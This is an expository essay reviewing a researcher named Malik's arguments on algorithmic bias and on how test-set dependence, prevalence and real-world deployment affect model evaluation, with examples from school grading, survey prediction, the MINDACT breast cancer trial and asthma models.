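Researchers who accept that AI systems discriminate disagree about whether anything besides the data can be at fault. In his 2019 essay for the Berkman Klein Center, *Can algorithms themselves be biased?*, Malik says he thinks the better question is whether statistical models can marginalize people, independently of the data.

In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) keeps the original question and answers yes. British students chanted the title phrase in 2020, after the pandemic stopped their final exams and officials used a model to adjust the grades their teachers gave. The model could not give a top grade to anyone whose school had never had one. It judged individuals by their group's record, which is what Malik objects to about central tendency.

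Stinson, a philosopher at Queen's University in Canada, defines an algorithm as a set of rules for a specific task, so the same rules can be fair for one task and unfair for another. Alphabetical order is harmless at a conference registration desk. But in 2020, Toronto-area school boards used it to assign online pupils to classes before they had hired enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, had to wait an extra two weeks, even though the data contained no error to correct.

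A more mathematical example is *k*-means, a method that divides points into *k* clusters by placing *k* centers as close to the points as possible overall. If the data contain one large, scattered group and one small group far away, *k*-means with two centers can put both in the large group. Mehrdad Ghadiri and colleagues changed what the method minimizes, and their version gave each group its own center.

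Averages can hide this kind of harm. If 90% of patients belong to one group, and a test is wrong for 5% of them and 40% of everyone else, its overall error rate is only 8.5%. Stinson points out that designers choose to maximize average accuracy and could choose differently. Stinson is therefore more hopeful than Malik, who suggests that treating people as individuals may require giving up scale and centralization. The improved *k*-means served the small group better without giving up scale, though it still represents everyone in that group by a single center.

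### The paper in 2026

If personalized scores are group averages, it is natural to ask how much they improve on a single average for everyone. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, measured this for 484 outcomes in the lives of American teenagers and their families. They used a long-running survey of children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000, and predicted outcomes at age 15 from information collected between birth and age nine. They fitted up to 15,160 models per outcome and scored the selected ones on families they had held back:

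*R*² = 1 − Σ (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² / Σ (*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²

Here *ŷ*ᵢ is the model's prediction and *ȳ* is the average in the data used to fit it. A perfect model scores 1, and one that predicts the average for everyone scores 0. The median score was 0.03, and 31% of outcomes scored 0 or less.

Cantrell and colleagues also compared each selected model with a regression on a single feature. The median improvement over the regression was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median score was 0.35, the median improvement was only 0.06. For height, the improvement was about 0.3, but the regression had used only the child's sex, and adding height percentile at age nine to it nearly eliminated the difference.

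These results suggest that Malik was, if anything, too generous, because he warned that people would misread accurate predictions, and few of the predictions here were accurate. But the results come from 2,121 families in one survey and concern events six years ahead, while social services often predict weeks or months ahead. Cantrell and colleagues, who used a reporting checklist that Malik had helped to write, also left out newer methods, including models trained in advance on many kinds of tables. On the other hand, they fitted and tested their models on children of the same generation, which is easier than deployment, where a system has to cope with changes over time like those that made Google Flu Trends fail.

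Other parts of the paper have aged badly. Malik wrote that self-driving cars needed people to adapt the environment to them, and that to ultimately succeed they would probably need human drivers to be trained as well. Waymo's driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, among drivers who have had no such training. The company prepares its cars by mapping its service areas in detail, which doesn't involve adapting the city to them.

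Malik also endorsed Yarden Katz's argument that image recognition cannot understand the context of famous historical photographs, such as those of segregation in the United States. He added that no amount of optimization could recover this context from pixels. That may still be true of pixels alone, but the limit mattered less than it seemed, because models trained on text as well as images can now explain many such photographs.

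Forecasting contests test his claim that machine learning can do nothing with a single case. In October 2026, AFP reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup the previous month, the first time an AI had won the contest, which is open to people and machines. Forecasting questions often concern events that will happen only once. A system that can read about the event, and about what caused similar ones, has information that a table of past cases lacks. It still learned from a vast number of other examples, so Malik's claim holds only in the literal sense that a model needs more than one observation. These victories don't contradict the survey results either, because a nine-year-old's daily life usually doesn't leave the large written record that public events do.

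The Mayo Clinic page on Malik's current research covers testing and monitoring healthcare models. It doesn't mention large language models or catastrophic risk from AI, so it is not evidence of his views on either.

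## How to tell whether a model works, from test sets to health care

A forecaster can check a prediction of next month's flu cases by waiting a month and counting them, but researchers usually test a model on data they already have. They fit it to one part, the training set, and measure its error on the rest, the test set. In *k*-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into *k* parts, use each part in turn as the test set, and average the errors. With five parts, each model is fitted to four-fifths of the data and tested on the remaining fifth, so every observation is used for testing once.

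The fourth choice in Malik's 2020 paper is to rely on this procedure. Machine learning researchers can claim to avoid questions about causes and constructs if they show that a model works on new cases, and in academic papers they almost always use cross-validation to show this. If the test is too easy, they have little else to support the claim.

Some well-known practices make models look better than they are. Researchers publish successes more often than failures, so some published results are due to luck. They also reuse test sets. Kaggle, which runs prediction contests, ranks entrants publicly on one test set but picks the winners on a second, hidden one, because people who keep resubmitting can fit their models to quirks of the first. Filtering the data can also inflate accuracy. Malik cites work by Cohen and Ruths in which accuracy fell from over 90% to barely 65% when they replaced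 the usual filtered data with a more representative sample.

Malik's own contribution concerns dependence, a statistical link that makes one observation informative about another. A test set that exactly copied the training set would be useless. He worked out what happens when the two sets only partly resemble each other.

### Why training error is too low

A model usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data. Optimism is how much a measured error understates the expected error on new, independent data. Malik starts from the statistician Bradley Efron's 2004 treatment of optimism, which uses squared errors.

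Write *Y*ᵢ for the *i*th of *n* training outcomes and *Ŷ*ᵢ for the model's prediction of it. For any two random quantities *A* and *B*, the expected squared difference is

E(*A* − *B*)² = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) + (E*A* − E*B*)² − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when *A* and *B* tend to be high or low together. For the training error, *A* is *Y*ᵢ and *B* is *Ŷ*ᵢ. For the true error, replace *Y*ᵢ with a new outcome that has the same mean and variance but had no influence on the model. The first three terms stay the same, and the covariance becomes zero. Subtracting the training error from the true error and averaging over all *n* observations leaves

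optimism = (2/*n*) Σ Cov(*Y*ᵢ, *Ŷ*ᵢ) = (2/*n*) tr Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which in this case are the covariances of each outcome with its own prediction. The more closely a model fits its training data, the larger this sum becomes. Suppose a model memorizes every outcome, and each outcome has independent noise with variance σ². Its training error is zero, but its optimism is 2σ², because the memorized outcome and the new one each have their own noise.

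### When the test set resembles the training set

A test set, whose outcomes the model never saw, removes this problem only if those outcomes are independent of the training outcomes, so that the covariance is zero. If they are not independent, the test error is optimistic too.

Malik calculates the size of the effect for a linear regression with an intercept. He gives the training and test sets the same *x* values and assumes that every pair of outcomes, within and between the two sets, has correlation ρ. The regression's predictions are *HY*₁, where *Y*₁ holds the training outcomes and *H* is a matrix that depends only on the *x* values. Each row of *H* adds up to 1, so for the test outcomes *Y*₂,

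(2/*n*) tr Cov(*Y*₂, *HY*₁) = (2/*n*) × *n*ρσ² = 2ρσ²

This is easier to see with the noise split in two. If every pair of outcomes has the same positive correlation, the noise behaves like the sum of one random shift shared by the whole data set, with variance ρσ², and separate noise for each observation, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The model's fitted intercept includes the shift. The test set has the same shift, so the shift causes no error there. A new data set has a different shift, and the difference between two independent shifts has variance 2ρσ².

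Malik's example has 100 points and a curve built from polynomial terms up to degree 20, which gives 21 coefficients. He sets ρ to 0.5 and σ² to 1. The noise within a data set then has variance 0.5, so the expected training error is 0.5 × (1 − 21/100) and the expected test error is 0.5 × (1 + 21/100). Adding 2ρσ², which is 1, to the test error gives the true error. He also simulated the process 10,000 times:

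| Error | Expected | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 0.395 | 0.396 |
| Test set | 0.605 | 0.607 |
| New, independent data | 1.605 | 1.606 |

The test set corrects for the 21 coefficients, but the test error is still less than half of the true error. It is even lower than the variance of a single outcome, and no model could have an error below that variance on independent data. The most common true error is only slightly higher than the most common test error, but a long tail of much larger errors raises the average true error.

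A correlation of 0.5 between every pair of observations is very strong. If ρ is 0.05, the same formulas give a test error of about 1.15 and a true error of about 1.25, so the test understates the error by 8% instead of 62%. The example shows that the bias can be large, but researchers would need to know the correlations in their own data to say how large it is. Errors in the opposite direction are unlikely to balance it, because they would require negative correlations, and 100 outcomes can't all have a correlation with one another below about −0.01.

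### Better splits, and data that no split can fix

The usual remedy is to split the data so that related observations stay together. In research that uses sensors to recognize activities such as walking, each person contributes many recordings. A random split puts recordings of the same person in both the training and test sets, so the model can do well by learning how those particular people move. Malik cites a case from Hammerla and Plötz in which the result fell from over 95% to about 78% when the researchers tested each person with a model fitted only to other people. His text describes this as a fall in error, but the figures must be accuracy, so the error rate more than quadrupled under the more realistic test.

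For data collected over time, the test set should come after the whole training set, preferably with a gap between them. Malik's fraternity study similarly tested a model on data from later weeks than its training data. The same men appeared in both periods, however, so the test measured the model's performance on new weeks but not on new people.

Networks are harder to split into training and test sets. If friends resemble each other, putting one in each set leaves information about the test set in the training set. Predicting the links themselves raises a similar problem. People often return a link or connect to a friend's friend, so the links in one set help to predict those in the other.

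Sometimes no split of the data works. In Malik's regression example, every observation is equally related to every other, so any test set will share the training set's shift. If all of a hospital's scans come from one machine that reads slightly high, dividing the scans differently won't reveal the fault, but scans from a second hospital might. Malik adds that researchers can't learn the pattern of dependence from data alone. They have to assume that some observations are independent, because any extra data could depend on the first data in unknown ways.

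### New in what sense?

Whether a fresh, independent data set is the right standard, as assumed so far, depends on what the model is for. Malik grants this in a footnote. For example, suppose each value in a daily series is φ times the previous one plus fresh noise with variance σ², and a model guesses a day's value by averaging the days on either side. If φ is positive, the guess and the true value have covariance σ²φ/(1 − φ²), so a random split gives a low error. That error would mislead someone forecasting next month, who won't have the following day's value, but a random split is the right test for someone filling in missing days in old records.

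The same goes for activity recognition. If a phone app will first learn from its owner's movements, testing it only on strangers is too harsh. Whether a test error is optimistic therefore depends on how well the split between training and test data matches the model's intended use, and a paper that reports the error without stating that use leaves its claim incomplete. This point belongs in Malik's main argument more than in a footnote, since researchers can use it to decide which dependence between training and test data to remove and which to keep.

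In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) compare errors in machine learning with those behind psychology's replication crisis. They argue that researchers in both fields trust certain procedures too readily, such as randomization in psychology and train-test splits in machine learning. Papers imply that their results hold beyond the data studied, but often leave out so much about how researchers got those results that nobody can refute them. Hullman and colleagues are more hopeful about machine learning than about social psychology, because machine learning researchers already treat failures to learn as technical problems to solve.

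Two years later, Nickel (2024), in *No Free Delivery Service*, reached a harsher conclusion about data that platforms collect passively. A film site learns what its users think of films they chose or that it recommended, so it has many ratings of popular films and hardly any of the rest. Nickel, a researcher at Meta, counts a test as valid only if its estimate θ is probably close to the true error *L* in all the situations consistent with the data and the researcher's assumptions:

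P(|θ − *L*| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap, and δ is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. He proves that, without strong assumptions about people's tastes, no test can meet this standard for the vast majority of such a system. Collecting more data in the same way is a very inefficient way to fix this. His result also covers some kinds of question answering by language models, since people write much more about some facts than about others.

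This goes beyond Malik, who thinks a careful split can often help. But Nickel gives every pair of user and film equal weight, including films the user would never consider. A company that cares only about films its users are likely to watch has an easier problem. Nickel also accepts that the ordinary method works when researchers control the sampling and draw their test cases at random from the cases they care about.

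### What happens when people use the predictions

A test on new data can show whether a model's predictions are accurate, but not whether acting on them helps. Malik describes Stevenson and Doleac's study of Virginia, where judges received scores for defendants' risk of reoffending. The judges followed the scores a little less than half the time. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but on average, imprisonment rates, sentence lengths and reoffending did not change. Among the judges who relied on the scores most, Black defendants' sentences became 17% longer, although race was not an input.

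Malik's main example of good practice is MINDACT, a randomized trial of a test that measures the activity of 70 genes in a breast tumor. By his account, the researchers who built the test in 2002 had data on 98 people and used cross-validation. The trial enrolled 6,693 women with early breast cancer at 112 hospitals in nine European countries. Doctors estimated each woman's risk both from clinical features, such as tumor size, and from the gene test. Women at high risk on both estimates were to have chemotherapy, and women at low risk on both were not. When the estimates differed, the trial assigned chemotherapy at random.

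Malik gives the number of women with conflicting results as 2,142. Piccart, van 't Veer and colleagues (2021), in *70-gene signature as an aid for treatment decisions in early breast cancer*, report that the trial randomized 2,187, and that later corrections to the risk results reduced the number in conflict to 2,144. They followed the women for a median of 8.7 years, and their results differ from Malik's reading of the 2016 report:

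| Clinical risk | Gene-test risk | Effect of chemotherapy, according to Malik | Alive without distant metastasis at 8 years, with and without chemotherapy | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | None | 92.0% and 89.4% | 0.66 (0.48–0.92) |
| Low | High | Worse outcomes | 92.3% and 90.8% | 0.85 (0.53–1.37) |

A hazard ratio below 1 means that women assigned to chemotherapy had a lower rate of metastasis or death. Malik's statement that chemotherapy had no effect in the first group was too strong even in 2016. The estimated benefit then was 1.5 percentage points, with a hazard ratio of 0.78 and a confidence interval from 0.50 to 1.21, so the trial had neither shown a benefit nor ruled one out. The later estimate for the second group does not support his claim of harm. It slightly favors chemotherapy, but the group's 690 women were too few to establish whether chemotherapy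 helps or harms.

Both comparisons were secondary. The main question was whether women in the first group who went without chemotherapy had a five-year rate of survival without distant metastasis that was reliably above 92%, which the researchers had defined in advance as good enough. The rate was 94.7% in 2016 and 95.1% in the update, and both intervals stayed above 92%. Malik also describes the genes as correlated with developing breast cancer, but the women already had it, and the test estimates the risk that it will spread.

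The longer follow-up matters most for younger women. Among women in the first group with the most common type of tumor, chemotherapy made a difference of 5.0 percentage points for those aged 50 or under, but only 0.2 points for those over 50. Piccart and colleagues think this may be because chemotherapy suppresses the ovaries. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and the interval for the younger women's difference runs from −0.5 to 10.4 points. Still, the same pattern appeared in a trial of a similar gene test.

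Malik wrote that the gene test could spare about 46% of women at high clinical risk from chemotherapy that was unlikely to help them. Based on the trial's corrected counts, the figure is about 30% if only those over 50 skip chemotherapy. His broader advice, to use the test as a second check on women at high clinical risk, still seems sound for older women.

These corrections strengthen Malik's case for testing in practice, since cross-validation on 98 people could not have revealed any of this, and five years of a large trial revealed only part of it. They also show how slowly such evidence arrives. The clinical risk calculator used for comparison has been unavailable since 2016, and Piccart and colleagues note that newer methods might classify fewer women as high risk. Malik complained that the original model was already old when the trial ended, and that regulation made it hard to replace.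 He also wanted to know how its errors were distributed among different groups of patients, including people outside Europe.

### Socioeconomic bias in health records

At Mayo, Malik worked on this last question with a team led by the pediatrician Young Juhn. Their 2022 paper, *Assessing socioeconomic bias in machine learning algorithms in health care*, compared how well existing models predicted asthma flare-ups in children from richer and poorer families. Medical records seldom include income, so the team used the HOUSES index, which estimates a family's socioeconomic status from four facts about its home.

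They measured performance with the balanced error rate, which gives equal weight to children who have a flare-up and children who don't:

balanced error rate = ½ (missed flare-ups / all flare-ups + false alarms / all children without one)

A useless model can have high accuracy. If 1% of patients have a condition, a model that always predicts that a patient doesn't have it is right 99% of the time, but its balanced error rate is 50%, the same as guessing.

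The balanced error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for the others, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*. If the rate for the others were 20%, it would be 27% for the poorest. Relevant information was missing from the records of 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others. Juhn told Mayo Clinic News Network that inaccurate records were a second problem. The missing data plausibly contribute to the gap, but the comparison can't show how much, because poorer children's asthma may also be harder to predict.

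Not all health models have this problem. The same review describes a model of patients' social risks that performed about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, and another project in which researchers reduced such differences with little loss of accuracy.

Malik was fifth of the paper's ten authors. Juhn, Ryu and colleagues (2021) had posted a preprint the previous August, *An individual-level socioeconomic measure for assessing algorithmic bias in health care settings*, which listed nine authors but not Malik. He probably joined after the team had designed the study, so the paper is better evidence of the kind of work he supports than of his own ideas.

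*Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, a more recent study that an author index lists among Malik's papers, applied the approach to dementia. It compared HOUSES with the Area Deprivation Index, which ranks small areas called census block groups. An area index gives a poor family in a rich neighborhood the same score as its neighbors. HOUSES can score them differently, but it was available for only one of the study's two groups of patients. A hospital that checks for bias with an area index alone could overlook some poor patients.

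These studies follow two of the five recommendations at the end of Malik's 2020 paper. They look for variation behind an overall average, although each group's error rate is still an average, and they are open about where models fail. They don't include the qualitative research he advised, such as asking families why their records are incomplete, and they don't test the models in a trial. The missing trial matters less, because he wanted such tests before anyone made strong claims that a model works, and these papers look for faults. Comparing groups is also no substitute for splitting data as he advised, because a test can be too easy for both rich and poor patients.

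### Judging a classifier like a medical test

Malik returned to the statistics of testing in a short talk on classifiers and diagnostic tests in April 2026. The American Statistical Association's programme lists him as first author. Medical researchers have long had to judge tests that sort people into sick and healthy, as many classifiers also do.

They usually report two figures. Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom a test identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. A patient with a positive result wants to know something else, the chance of actually being sick, and this depends on how common the disease is:

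chance = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If a test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a positive result is right 77% of the time in a clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, but only 14% of the time in a screening program where 2% have it. Varoquaux and Colliot, in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models and Their Diagnostic Value*, treat this effect of prevalence as a general problem for machine learning, along with the fact that some mistakes do more harm than others. A developer who tests a model on a balanced sample of sick and healthy people can easily overestimate how well it will work in a population where few are sick.

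Malik had already recommended one method that also serves to compare diagnostic tests. McNemar's test compares two classifiers on the same cases and uses only those where exactly one of them is right. If the first alone is right *b* times and the second alone *c* times, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

With *b* = 60 and *c* = 40, the statistic equals 4, just above the usual threshold of 3.84 for statistical significance. Malik warned that this threshold is too low for a popular benchmark, because nobody knows how many other models researchers have tried on it. The standard version of the test also assumes that cases are independent. If those 100 cases were ten scans each from ten patients, the evidence would be weaker than the same result from 100 independent cases.
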